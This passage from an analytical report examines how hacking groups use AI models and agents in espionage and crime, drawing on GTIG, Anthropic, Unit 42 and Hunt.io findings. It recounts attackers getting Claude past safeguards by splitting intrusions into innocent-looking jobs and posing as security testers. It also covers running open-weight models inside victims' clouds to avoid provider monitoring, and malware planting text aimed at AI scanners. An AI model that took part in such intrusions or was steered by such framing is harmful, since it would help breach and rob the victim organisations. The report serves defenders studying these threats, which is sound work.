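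- In Taiwan, they breached two companies, a chemical manufacturer and a maker of telecoms equipment. Eight others, including shipping and drone companies, saw only reconnaissance.

Hunt.io's title refers to four countries. The fourth is the United States, where the evidence consists of scans of two NASA hosts and unfinished copies of web pages belonging to the D.C. Council and a Pennsylvania county. The copies were apparently meant for phishing, but Hunt.io found no code in them for stealing passwords. It also found no break-ins in the United States. Hunt.io's summary lists exploitation of government systems in Taiwan, but the two Taiwanese victims the report describes are companies.

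The attackers also went after financial targets. They extracted details of four administrator accounts from a large payment processor and tried to guess passwords for billing systems in Europe, Australia and Asia. Hunt.io treats this as a second objective of the same operation. The motive could be espionage, since payment records show who buys what, or theft on the side, but it isn't clear from the files which.

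In the attacks on governments, Claude Code ran commands, handled several tasks at once and kept sessions going, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and wrote scripts. Claude Code is Anthropic's program, but it runs on the user's computer and can connect to other companies' models. Hunt.io describes DeepSeek as the underlying model, so Anthropic's own model may have contributed little or nothing. If so, Anthropic would have had few requests to inspect or refuse.

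The server held hundreds of files of model output from sessions between 8 and 12 June. One file contained instructions for Claude Code to build, test and refine the copied web pages, which is good evidence that an agent handled that job. It is less clear how much of the break-ins agents carried out. Hunt.io found that the models reworked attacks after failures, but it also describes "hands-on" exploitation and test entries that the attackers had typed into the Thai system. Hunt.io thought the inconsistent folder names suggested several people working independently, rather than a single automated pipeline. People probably chose the victims and steered each intrusion while agents did much of the work in between, but Hunt.io doesn't publish a step-by-step record like the one from Hermes Agent.

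### Where agents helped criminals

In the criminal cases, scanning is the most visible use of agents and probably the least important, since an agent usually just runs a conventional scanner. Judgement helps in the search for victims before and after a scan. DeepSeek picked which software to attack and which servers to sample, and the Bissa operator used AI tools to improve a system that ranked victims by value. A conventional program can also rank victims, as the scoring script in Hong Kong did, but someone has to write its rules and correct them when they give poor results.

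Troubleshooting comes up more consistently. The DFIR Report and Talos both describe AI tools that helped attackers find out why something had failed and try again. Rapid7 found a similar pattern on an exposed server with more than 1,000 files, where criminals were testing ways to deliver malware. They used AI to write lures and documentation and to automate their tests. This kind of help saves attackers hours of work on broken scripts, and it doesn't require an agent that can break in by itself.

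An agent can also stay involved well after the break-in. CloudSEK found an open directory with well over 100,000 files, including agent transcripts and folders for individual targets. Between 20 and 28 July, the operator gathered stolen cryptocurrency wallet keys into combined lists, worked on a new control system and installed a program that mines cryptocurrency.

A larger, more recent AI-assisted campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026). It averaged fewer than three logins per server, so it seems to have depended on reaching many machines rather than on finding a few that held many logins. If Recon collected secrets at a similar rate per server, its total would have come from about 9,000 servers, but nothing published shows that it did.

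### Who leaves a server open

These cases mostly exclude careful attackers, such as groups that password-protect their servers or wipe them after each operation, however much those groups use agents. The agents' poor results in the Unit 42 case may therefore be weak evidence of what a more careful and skilled operator could achieve.

Carelessness does not always indicate low skill, though. The operator in that case had emptied folders of attack tools after use and limited the logs that Codex kept. The server became public because Hermes Agent, responding to a Telegram message, started a file-sharing service in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. This exposed passwords for AI services, target lists and the agent's own logs. Unit 42 notes that the agent created evidence that a person doing the same work would not have created.

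If agents often make this mistake, estimates based on open servers will overstate how common agents are, because attackers who use agents will be easier to find than those who don't. Security firms also choose which finds to publish, as Google does, and none reports how many open servers it examined without finding any AI.

The Talos, Unit 42 and Hunt.io cases are also weak evidence that agents are mainly a tool of Chinese-speaking attackers. Hunt.io started from malware with suspected links to China, so it was likely to find more China-linked activity, and Trend Micro's logs came from a Russian speaker. The better-resourced espionage groups may be missing altogether. For example, UNC6508, which GTIG suspects of running AI models inside its victims' cloud systems, may keep very little on its own servers.

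## Cloud investigations: an AI model run inside victims' own systems

If UNC6508 runs AI models on its victims' computers, most of the evidence of what it does with them will be in the victims' cloud accounts. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that GTIG suspects the group installed an open-weight model in cloud environments it had broken into. A model run this way uses the victims' computing power, and the attackers don't have to send their requests to an AI company that might be watching for abuse.

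Neither Ticong nor Gizmodo names the model or the victims, or says how many victims there were. Gizmodo writes that the cloud environments belonged to the group's "targets", which suggests that the owners were the research institutions the group usually spies on, but they may have been unrelated organisations with useful hardware.

### What Google was unsure about

Much of the coverage was more certain than Google. Ticong's headline says Google found "Chinese hackers", although the article repeatedly uses the word "suspected". International Business Times opens by stating as fact that hackers linked to China are installing AI models on networks they have breached. Gizmodo writes that UNC6508 "has been observed" using one.

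The doubt could be about whether a model was there, whether UNC6508 installed it, or whether whoever installed it was connected to China. Ticong first describes the link with China as "suspected", then says that GTIG suspects UNC6508 of carrying out the activity. The most natural reading is that GTIG had good evidence of the model and was less sure who had put it there. Google could hardly have known that the model was open-weight without finding the model itself, a record of its installation or someone's plans to install it. Plans alone would be much weaker evidence that it was ever installed.

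### The June 2026 investigation

Google has published far more about the group's earlier work. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 15 June 2026) describes a long campaign against medical, academic and military research institutions in North America. The targets included hospitals, universities, military health institutions and health regulators, with combined research budgets in the billions of dollars.

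The group consistently targeted REDCap, web software that researchers use to build surveys and databases for medical studies. REDCap lets administrators keep an old version running beside the current one, so an institution that installs every update can still be exposed through an old version that nobody deleted. Whitsell and colleagues saw the group looking for such versions at several organisations, but could not confirm how the group first got into the server they studied most closely.

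That server belonged to a medical research institution, and the intrusion began in September 2023. The attackers searched the server for passwords and installed a simple tool to keep their access. Three months later they added INFINITERED, malware built for REDCap. It recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in, then hid them in one of REDCap's database tables. It also let the attackers run commands and copy files. When administrators upgraded REDCap, INFINITERED inserted itself into the new version.

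More than a year after the break-in, the attackers used the passwords they had collected to get into an administrator's account for the institution's wider systems. They then created an email rule, a tool organisations use to manage messages that contain particular words or number patterns, for example to stop confidential data from leaving. The attackers' rule silently copied matching messages to a Gmail account they controlled. It looked for nearly 150 keywords and search terms, according to the Daily Mirror's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*.

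The search terms covered military strategy, advanced technology and medical research. Whitsell and colleagues say the group's interests included AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and American operations in the Indo-Pacific. One search term was Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. The group remained active at the institution until November 2025, 26 months after the break-in. Google disabled the Gmail account, disrupted the group's infrastructure and notified the other organisations in the United States and Canada where it found INFINITERED.

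AI appears in this investigation only as a subject the group wanted to collect information on. The attackers misspelled the email rule's name as "Patroit" and made mistakes in several search terms, which led Whitsell and colleagues to suggest that a person maintained the list. UNC6508 spied effectively for two years with patience, custom malware and no visible help from AI. It also had experience with cloud systems, since INFINITERED took extra steps to survive upgrades on one of Amazon's hosting services.

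By September, Google was giving more weight to the group's interest in AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6508 "specifically targets proprietary AI research" at academic, medical and military institutions. The group may have changed its priorities, but it seems at least as likely that Google chose the part of the group's activity that suited a report about AI.

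### How Google connects an intrusion to UNC6508

Investigators attribute an intrusion mainly by comparing it with earlier ones. Whitsell and colleagues attribute the REDCap campaign to UNC6508 because of overlapping infrastructure, the repeated use of INFINITERED and the choice of medical and defence targets. Custom malware is usually good evidence, because few outsiders have a copy. But if Google partly defines UNC6508 as the group that uses INFINITERED, finding the malware supports the label almost automatically and is weaker evidence of who the attackers are.

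Google has "high confidence" that UNC6508 carried out the campaign. It is more careful about linking the group to the Chinese state. Whitsell and colleagues write that the group's priorities "align with historic PRC state-sponsored espionage trends". CP24 (2026) reports a similar assessment from Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, who found the group's methods broadly consistent with many years of Chinese-linked hacking. Infosecurity Magazine goes somewhat further, calling UNC6508 a "nation-state actor".

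Still, the evidence for a connection to China seems fairly strong. An ordinary criminal would have little use for emails about Indo-Pacific military operations, and the hackers' interest in Chikungunya fits the timing of the Guangdong outbreak. The same evidence would fit a government agency, a contractor working for one, or a private group that hoped to sell to one.

Google's high confidence in June does not extend to the model it reported in September. Anyone can download an open-weight model and the software needed to run it, so finding them on a system does not identify who installed them. Even a Chinese model would not point to a Chinese user. Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as how the intruder got in, which addresses they used and whether INFINITERED was on a neighbouring machine.

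The addresses are less useful too, because UNC6508 sends its traffic through hacked routers, home internet connections and rented servers, and it used only American addresses to reach the Gmail account and the stolen administrator account. We would expect the word "suspected" if some of these traces matched and others were missing.

China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June investigation, according to CP24, which adds that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning hacking. Responding to an earlier Google report about a different group, UNC2814, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu said that China "consistently opposes and combats hacking activities in accordance with the law" and rejected the use of cybersecurity issues to "smear or slander China", according to KSL's *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally*.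 The quoted statement doesn't address Google's technical evidence.

### What the attackers gain

An AI company that can see the requests to its model may learn about an operation while it is still under way, and can then close the account and share what it learned. For example, Anthropic (2026) described a Russian espionage operator whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed hacking tools when security products detected them.

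The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham, chief technology officer of the security company Armadin, says an attacker can operate such a model "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

But UNC6508 could have hidden its requests from AI companies just as well by running the model on its own computers. Using the victims' cloud systems must have had some other advantage, even if only convenience.

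The hackers may have wanted free computing power. A model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 30 gigabytes of memory if each parameter occupies one byte. A single data-centre graphics chip can hold that, but a model with several hundred billion parameters needs several chips. If a cloud provider charged $3 an hour for each chip, a machine with eight would cost the victim about $17,000 a month. Criminals steal computing power to avoid such bills, and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. An espionage group with a government budget might care less about the money.

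The model's location may have mattered more. A model inside the victim's cloud can process documents before the attackers copy anything out. Defenders look for large outgoing transfers, and the attackers could make theirs smaller by taking only the useful material. A research server that suddenly sent thousands of requests to a commercial AI service might also attract attention, whereas requests to a local model can stay inside the network. These advantages are plausible, but there is no public evidence that the group chose the location for these reasons.

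### What the attackers give up

Lanham's point about defenders applies only when attackers use their own machines. In a victim's cloud, the owner can notice heavy use of graphics chips, as well as the new machines and larger bill that mass scanning also produces. Running a model there is a real risk for attackers who want to stay for two years.

That risk would be smaller at UNC6508's usual targets, research institutions. They already use a lot of computing power, which Ticong points out could make an unauthorised AI model easier to overlook. A machine with several graphics chips might look like another department's experiment, especially if an administrator's account had created it. Changing the stolen password would not necessarily end the activity, because servers and scheduled jobs can keep running after the attacker loses the account.

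A victim who finds the machine might recover from its disk the model, its settings and, if the attackers left logging on, the text of their requests. But the victim is the only organisation able to read those records, and until it finds the machine it may not know that the model exists.

The attackers also give up some ability, because the strongest commercial models are not available to download. That gap narrowed in 2026. Axios reports that in two security evaluations, by Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. It cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. Users of Russian-language hacking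 forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards.

Lawfare argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the most advanced models. It discusses an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write attack code and collect data. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Lawfare thinks Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running locally, could now automate the work to the same degree. This is a judgement about what would happen, but the test results for GLM-5.2 make it believable.

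Such results still don't show that an open-weight model can run a long intrusion, and the DeepSeek agent in the Unit 42 case didn't breach anything. Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware and attack code found in real use isn't "that good right now". He thinks most attackers lack the skill to use AI on a massive scale. Lack of skill is probably less of a limit for UNC6508, which built INFINITERED.

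The most capable open-weight models tend to be very large, so they need more chips and are harder to hide. A small model on one chip would be much harder to notice but might perform well below GLM-5.2. Without knowing which model UNC6508 is suspected of using, we can't tell how much ability the group gave up to stay hidden.

### What the model was for

Neither Ticong nor Gizmodo says what the attackers did with the model. The attackers could have given it tools and a goal and run it as an agent, or used it only as a chatbot and done the rest themselves.

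The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated", does give a purpose, stating that the hackers used models on breached networks "to automate cyber intrusions and evade detection". The summary probably combines two of Google's findings, that one group was suspected of running a model in its victims' clouds and that various attackers were automating parts of their intrusions. It is not good evidence that UNC6508's model directed an attack.

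A better clue comes from a Google sentence quoted by Gizmodo, which says a threat actor "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including by running open models locally and looking for vulnerabilities in AI models themselves. Gizmodo added the name UNC6508 in brackets, so the link to that group depends on Gizmodo having read the surrounding text correctly. If it did, the group was still learning, and it may have installed the model to practise or to study its weaknesses.

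That sentence may also indicate where some of Google's evidence came from. People learning to set up a local model often ask another model for help, and Google has seen other China-linked groups ask Gemini questions. If UNC6508 asked Gemini for help with its local model, Google could have learned about that model from the requests, even though it couldn't monitor the model itself.

The group might also have used the model to sort stolen email, though this is only a guess. A list of 150 search terms, some of them misspelled, misses many relevant messages and catches many useless ones. A fairly small model could check whether each message concerned a topic such as drone research. This would suit a group that had spent years collecting documents, and it would not require an agent.

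Records of the attackers' requests to the model would settle the question. Agent instruction files on the same machine would suggest that the attackers had at least prepared an agent, and network logs could show whether that machine connected to others during the intrusion. If Google had found an agent directing an intrusion from inside a victim's cloud, it would probably have publicised it.

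## Account logs at AI companies: what state-backed groups asked models to do

A hacking group that uses a commercial model gives up the privacy that UNC6508 may have wanted, because the AI company can read its requests. The Gemini cases in the September report seem to be based largely on records of such requests, as do Anthropic's accounts of attacks that used Claude.

### How a company links an account to a group

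The name on an account is of little use in identifying an attacker, because attackers invent names and some use other people's accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Looking up the key's owner would have identified that company, which was one of the victims.

Investigators try to identify the group behind an account from what the user does. A user may paste in the address of a server that the group has used before, ask the model to fix malware that analysts have seen only one group use, or name the next target. Language, working hours and payment details can link several accounts to the same people. Google has an advantage because GTIG already tracks many groups' servers and malware and can compare them with what Gemini users type.

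Anthropic labels these users with GTG numbers, short for "Generative Threat Group". It linked one of them, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage because an operator with the handle "JackPoterz" spoke Russian, the most frequent targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and the methods resembled those of Russian state hackers. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It does not say that it identified the group independently.

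A request that matches a later attack is better evidence. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes such a case from Google's February 2026 report. A known Chinese group had used Gemini to gather information on particular people in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in various countries. Google disabled the group's assets, but said the group's campaign included "similar targets in Pakistan". Those targets were not necessarily the same people, and a group that spies on Pakistan might have chosen them without Gemini's help.

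### Requests and results

A chatbot log usually ends with the answer. The user copies the script or email into another program, and the AI company can't see whether anyone used it or whether it worked. The request may also look innocent. The Record gives the example of a North Korean group that used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, as a recruiter might. Google thought the group was gathering material for phishing, and probably based this more on who was asking than on the questions.

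APT42, an Iranian group, made its intent to deceive more obvious. It gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to engage. But the log shows only the attempt, and Google would have needed the target's messages to learn whether the deception worked.

Agents leave fuller logs because the result of each command, including any stolen data, has to go back to the model before the agent can choose the next command. The AI company records those results, so it can follow an intrusion almost as closely as the attacker can. But the logs contain only what the model received and produced, including its mistakes. If the model lists a password that doesn't work, for example, someone has to check with the victim to find out.

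### The September Gemini cases

Press accounts of the September report describe two China-linked cases, one Russian and one Iranian. None of the four comes with a confirmed victim.

The first China-linked group wanted Gemini's help designing an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses. Companies pay for such tests, but an espionage group would presumably run them without permission. According to Mitchell, the agent would observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks. These would include port scanning, which finds the services a machine offers to the network, and service parsing, which identifies the machine's software from its replies.

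Conventional tools have done both tasks for decades. The framework would have added reasoning between them, such as noticing that one machine looks like a backup server and examining it first. According to CyberInsider, the group tried to build the framework but did not succeed. Gemini may have refused to help, the design may not have worked, or Google may have closed the accounts first.

It is a little odd that the group was building such a framework, because by 2026 anyone could download one. Anthropic names PentAGI as an example, and the criminals Cisco Talos investigated had installed PentestGPT. The espionage group may have wanted a tool that defenders would not recognise, or it may have been less advanced than people expect state-backed hackers to be. Either way, its requests are only weak evidence that it was ahead of other attackers.

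The second China-linked group was more ambitious. It was experimenting with AI coding tools to build a pipeline that would break into systems and then keep working inside them. Mitchell reports that the group asked multiple models to write attack scripts, draft phishing messages for chosen recipients and fix errors. These are ordinary chatbot requests, and only the pipeline the group hoped to build would have been automated. Mitchell mentions no attack that used it.

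If some of those models belonged to other companies, Google must have had a source besides Gemini's logs, perhaps one of the group's own servers. Splitting the work among companies would also have made the group harder to catch, since each company might see only a small part of it, such as a request to fix a script or improve the English in an email.

The Russian case involved monitoring rather than breaking into systems. UNC5792, a Russia-based group, experimented with AI models in bots that monitor channels on Telegram, a messaging service, for information of interest to the Russian authorities. A keyword search can do this crudely, but a model can recognise that a post describes troop movements even if it contains none of the expected words. The model may only have sorted messages, while an ordinary program chose the channels and fetched the posts, in which case the bot would not count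 as an agent.

Accounts of the Iranian case differ. Mitchell writes that operators used AI to write prompts for image generators, which then produced pictures for false personas. Gizmodo says that they used Gemini itself to generate deepfakes, and that the model set the details of the images "autonomously". Mitchell's version seems more likely, because the passage Gizmodo quotes from Google lists details that a person would put in a prompt for an image generator, such as "camera angles, studio lighting, and realistic facial textures". If so, the model was expanding short descriptions into longer ones, which is useful but involves little autonomy.

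The Iranian operators also used AI to draft narratives that suited the state. Across influence operations, Google found that AI had made operators more productive at translating, writing and creating personas, but according to Mitchell it had not yet produced a major leap. Google had also not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

A likely explanation for this is that writing was never the hardest part. An operator who can produce a thousand posts a day still needs accounts that the platforms don't delete and readers who pay attention. Lack of interest doesn't explain it, since in February The Record listed China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia as countries whose groups used Gemini to produce political satire and propaganda. The finding on bots is less certain than the one on productivity, because a bot that passed for a person would be the hardest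 kind for Google to notice.

### Anthropic's November 2025 case

Anthropic's account of a group it calls GTG-1002 goes much further than any of the Gemini cases. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It traced the operation over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

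Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, explains how the attackers got Claude to take part. They built a framework around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Most of their hacking tools were free and widely available, and they wrote code mainly to connect those tools to the model.

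People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to map a target, find a flaw, write an attack and use it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, where it copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value. A person then took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep.

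Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It is unclear what these percentages measure, but it is probably something besides hours, because people account for at most about 14% of the time in the two examples, and perhaps as little as 1%. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which would not include work the attackers did away from Claude. Building the framework may have taken weeks, and the human share was larger if that counts as part of the attack.

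The speed of the requests is still good evidence of automation, because at its peak the system carried out several operations a second for sustained periods, faster than anyone can type.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions", although it says the confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies. If a handful means five, the attackers breached about one target in six, which might be enough for a spy agency. There is some evidence that they passed their access on to other teams, so they apparently considered it useful.

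Claude's invented findings hindered the attackers, and Anthropic called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) describes the approach as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful", and thinks it looked like an experiment on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Noise is a serious fault in espionage, and in this case the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection.

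Security researchers argued about Anthropic's report as soon as it appeared, and one common criticism was that Anthropic had released too little evidence for anyone to check its claims. The security company Evoke Security (2025), which mentions the "ensuing nerd controversy", thought AI would make attacks faster without changing the techniques.

The criticism is fair. The report names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file names that other defenders can look for in their own records. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic believes the group was Chinese or state-sponsored. Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out the victims' names, but a weaker one for leaving out every address the attackers used.

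Still, it seems unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the whole campaign. Reporting it meant admitting that attackers had manipulated its model into helping them, and Anthropic also told the authorities and affected organisations, who could have contradicted it. The connection to the Chinese state is harder to assess, because readers have only Anthropic's word for it.

### What AI companies have reported since

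Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covered the previous nine months, included indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, the Russian group. The group had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It automatically rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and it used AI to research targets, set up phishing servers, run commands on victims' systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for these workflows.

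This group's thefts are much better documented than those of GTG-1002:

- It exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.
- It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so that it could direct guests to its malware. It was particularly interested in guests connected with Ukraine.
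- It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

Microsoft's July 2026 report on the hotel method supports part of Anthropic's account, but evidence of the method doesn't show how much of the work AI did. OpenAI's part in the cases described so far is limited to the requests it blocked and the account it disabled in the Unit 42 case.

Anthropic's September report also describes a Chinese case, summarised in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Chinese-speaking operators, including undergraduates at a Chinese university, had Claude look for software flaws around the clock. A lead agent divided the work among other agents and kept notes between sessions. One project on network equipment produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month. Some may have been false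 alarms, given Claude's record in 2025, and CyberScoop doesn't mention any attacks that used them. The case is therefore compatible with Google's statement that it had not seen attackers' systems both find and exploit zero-days without human help.

Anthropic writes that the operating model of November 2025 has now spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. The range of cases supports this. In one criminal case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of cloud access tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse, so they don't show how common the method has become within each class.

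### Do China-linked groups lead?

These cases suggest at most that China-linked groups were early to use agents and appear often in the public record, not that those groups are ahead now.

The coverage of the September report includes no ranking of countries by Google. International Business Times puts Chinese espionage groups "among" the adopters, which doesn't indicate their rank. Headlines seem to have depended partly on the audience. International Business Times led with Chinese hackers, while Kahan (2026), in *גוגל*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, announced that Iran had moved to using AI in its cyber operations.

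In February, John Hultquist told The Record that it was difficult to compare countries, because North Korea and Iran had been early to use AI for social engineering while Chinese groups were developing various uses for agents. His comments suggest that Chinese groups led in agents, though mostly in experiments, since the February issue of Google's tracker described attackers as only beginning to take an interest in agentic AI. In May, Google said groups linked to China and North Korea were strongly interested in using AI to find software flaws.

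The main cases from account logs and related evidence compare as follows:

| Case | Attributed to | What the AI was for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*) | Chinese state-sponsored group | Most stages of an intrusion | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed breaches |
| Testing agent, 2026 (CyberInsider) | China-linked group | Scanning and exploring networks | Attempts to build it |
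| Attack pipeline, 2026 (Mitchell) | China-linked group | Breaking in and working inside systems | Experiments, no reported victims |
| GTG-20006, 2025–26 (Anthropic) | Russian espionage group | Most stages, including rebuilding malware | More than 20 targets, large thefts |
| Telegram bots, 2026 (Mitchell) | UNC5792, based in Russia | Analysing channels | Experiments |
| False personas, 2026 (Mitchell) | Iranian operators | Image prompts and narratives | In use, effect unknown |

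China-linked groups account for three of the four cases that involve agents or plans for them. The servers that Hunt.io found would add another, and UNC6508 might add one more if its suspected model ran as an agent. But these numbers are small, and a "case" can be anything from a few questions to months of spying. China may also have more hacking groups, which would produce more cases even if its groups were no more likely to use agents. If a fifth of the active groups in each of two countries used agents, a country with 20 groups would produce four cases and a country with five would produce one.

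In terms of what each group achieved, the November 2025 campaign is the best evidence for a Chinese lead, because it came early and had real victims. The two Chinese projects that involved Gemini add little, since neither has a known victim. The Russian operation, GTG-20006, seems to have been more mature, with agents supporting custom malware, phishing and the handling of stolen data. It is also the best-documented example of a group that had made agents part of regular espionage by the summer of 2026.

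American companies' logs are also a poor sample of the world's hackers. A group appears in them only if it uses an American model and the company recognises it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool*, on Google's January 2025 findings, reports that Russian groups used Gemini relatively little, possibly because they avoided it. At least one Russian group, GTG-20006, later relied heavily on an American model, but others may still avoid them. Chinese groups can use strong Chinese models, so American companies may miss much of what they do too.

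Requests to Chinese services can still end up in American companies' logs. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic alleges two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as their own. One user, who Anthropic thinks is likely affiliated with China's army, exposed surveillance footage this way. Anthropic's logs may therefore include some Chinese users who had tried to avoid American companies, which makes its sample even more unusual.

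Companies also publish only a small part of what they find. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. There may be fewer attackers than accounts, since one attacker can hold many, but 832 is far more than the few cases Anthropic describes at length. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into an established list of attack techniques, which it says has no categories yet for the behaviour that sets the most dangerous users apart. Until companies agree on how to record the use of agents, adding up their cases by country will not be very informative.

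Some of the most capable groups may use AI in ways that barely stand out in a log. Uren describes SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. The security company Bitdefender links the group to China with medium confidence and found seven families of its remote-access malware, five of them previously undocumented. The code contained signs of AI help, such as leftover test functions. Two of the programs shared a design although they were in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects the group gave an AI the same specification twice, but says the similarity is not conclusive.

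Uren considers this the first compelling evidence of a competent espionage group making AI part of its normal work. He gives no indication that agents carried out SilkParasite's intrusions. If the group used a commercial model, its requests may have looked much like any other software team's.

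## Malware analysis: TeamPCP's attacks on coding tools and AI assistants

TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780, appears in the September report mainly because it attacks the AI tools that programmers use. It hides malware in software that people install from sources they trust. Much of the evidence comes from analysis of the malware.

TeamPCP emerged in late 2025. Austin Larsen of GTIG calls it "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured crew (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*).

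### How one poisoned package reaches many organisations

Programmers download much of their code as packages, which are ready-made pieces of software for common jobs. PyPI supplies packages for the Python language and npm for JavaScript, while Docker Hub holds whole programs that are ready to run. Installing a package often installs others it depends on, so a company may run code that nobody there chose. Many companies also use build pipelines, which assemble, test and publish each new version of a product and may download the latest packages without anyone reviewing them.

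A pipeline needs credentials to do this work. Malware in one package can copy them, and if they include a token for publishing another package, the attackers can add malware to that package too.

The attacks of March 2026 followed this pattern. According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), they started with one stolen credential that nobody had revoked, from the pipeline of Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws. ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a tracker kept by Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, explains that the malicious changes never entered Trivy's main code, where a reviewer might have noticed them. The attackers attached a new version label to changes stored elsewhere, and the label alone started a build.

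TeamPCP compromised the security tool Trivy on 19 March. Within six days it had also reached KICS, another security tool, and LiteLLM, which connects programs to more than 100 AI models. Risk Ledger's *The TeamPCP Campaign* cites an estimate by Wiz that LiteLLM is present in about 36% of cloud environments. Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP's Supply Chain Attacks* describes how the attackers poisoned KICS again in April and used stolen npm tokens to take over a Bitwarden password tool. In May a developer at GitHub installed a poisoned extension, and TeamPCP claimed to have taken at least 3,800 of the company's code repositories.

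CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) counts more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines as potentially exposed, but warns that the malicious code did not necessarily run in all of them. Some organisations may therefore have had a poisoned package without losing credentials to it. Krebs makes a stronger claim, citing CloudSEK as finding that the LiteLLM attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

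*Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports a police estimate of more than 1,000 compromised organisations, 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of stolen data. At the press conference, police described the organisations as "potentially compromised", so even the figure of 1,000 may include some that lost nothing.

### SANDCLOCK and DUSTMAKER

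TeamPCP has used two main credential stealers. GTIG compared them in a statement to The Hacker News:

| | SANDCLOCK | DUSTMAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | March and April 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Language | Mainly Python | JavaScript |
| Where it runs | Linux, with functions for Kubernetes | Several operating systems, with a focus on build pipelines |
| Escape from containers | Yes | No |
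| What it steals | Cloud and developer credentials, cryptocurrency wallets | Mainly credentials, and wallets in some variants |
| Techniques aimed at AI tools | None | Planted files and text for AI scanners |

Kubernetes is software that manages containers, the isolated environments in which many cloud programs run. Malware that escapes from a container can reach the machine underneath and perhaps the other programs on it. DUSTMAKER lacks this ability, and TeamPCP may have found that it no longer needed it. Code running in a pipeline can usually reach the pipeline's credentials, and a cloud key can give access to far more than one machine.

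SANDCLOCK had no techniques aimed at AI, but the attackers used it in the March compromises, including the one that affected LiteLLM. LiteLLM was a good target because it connects a company to several AI providers and is therefore likely to handle the keys for all of them.

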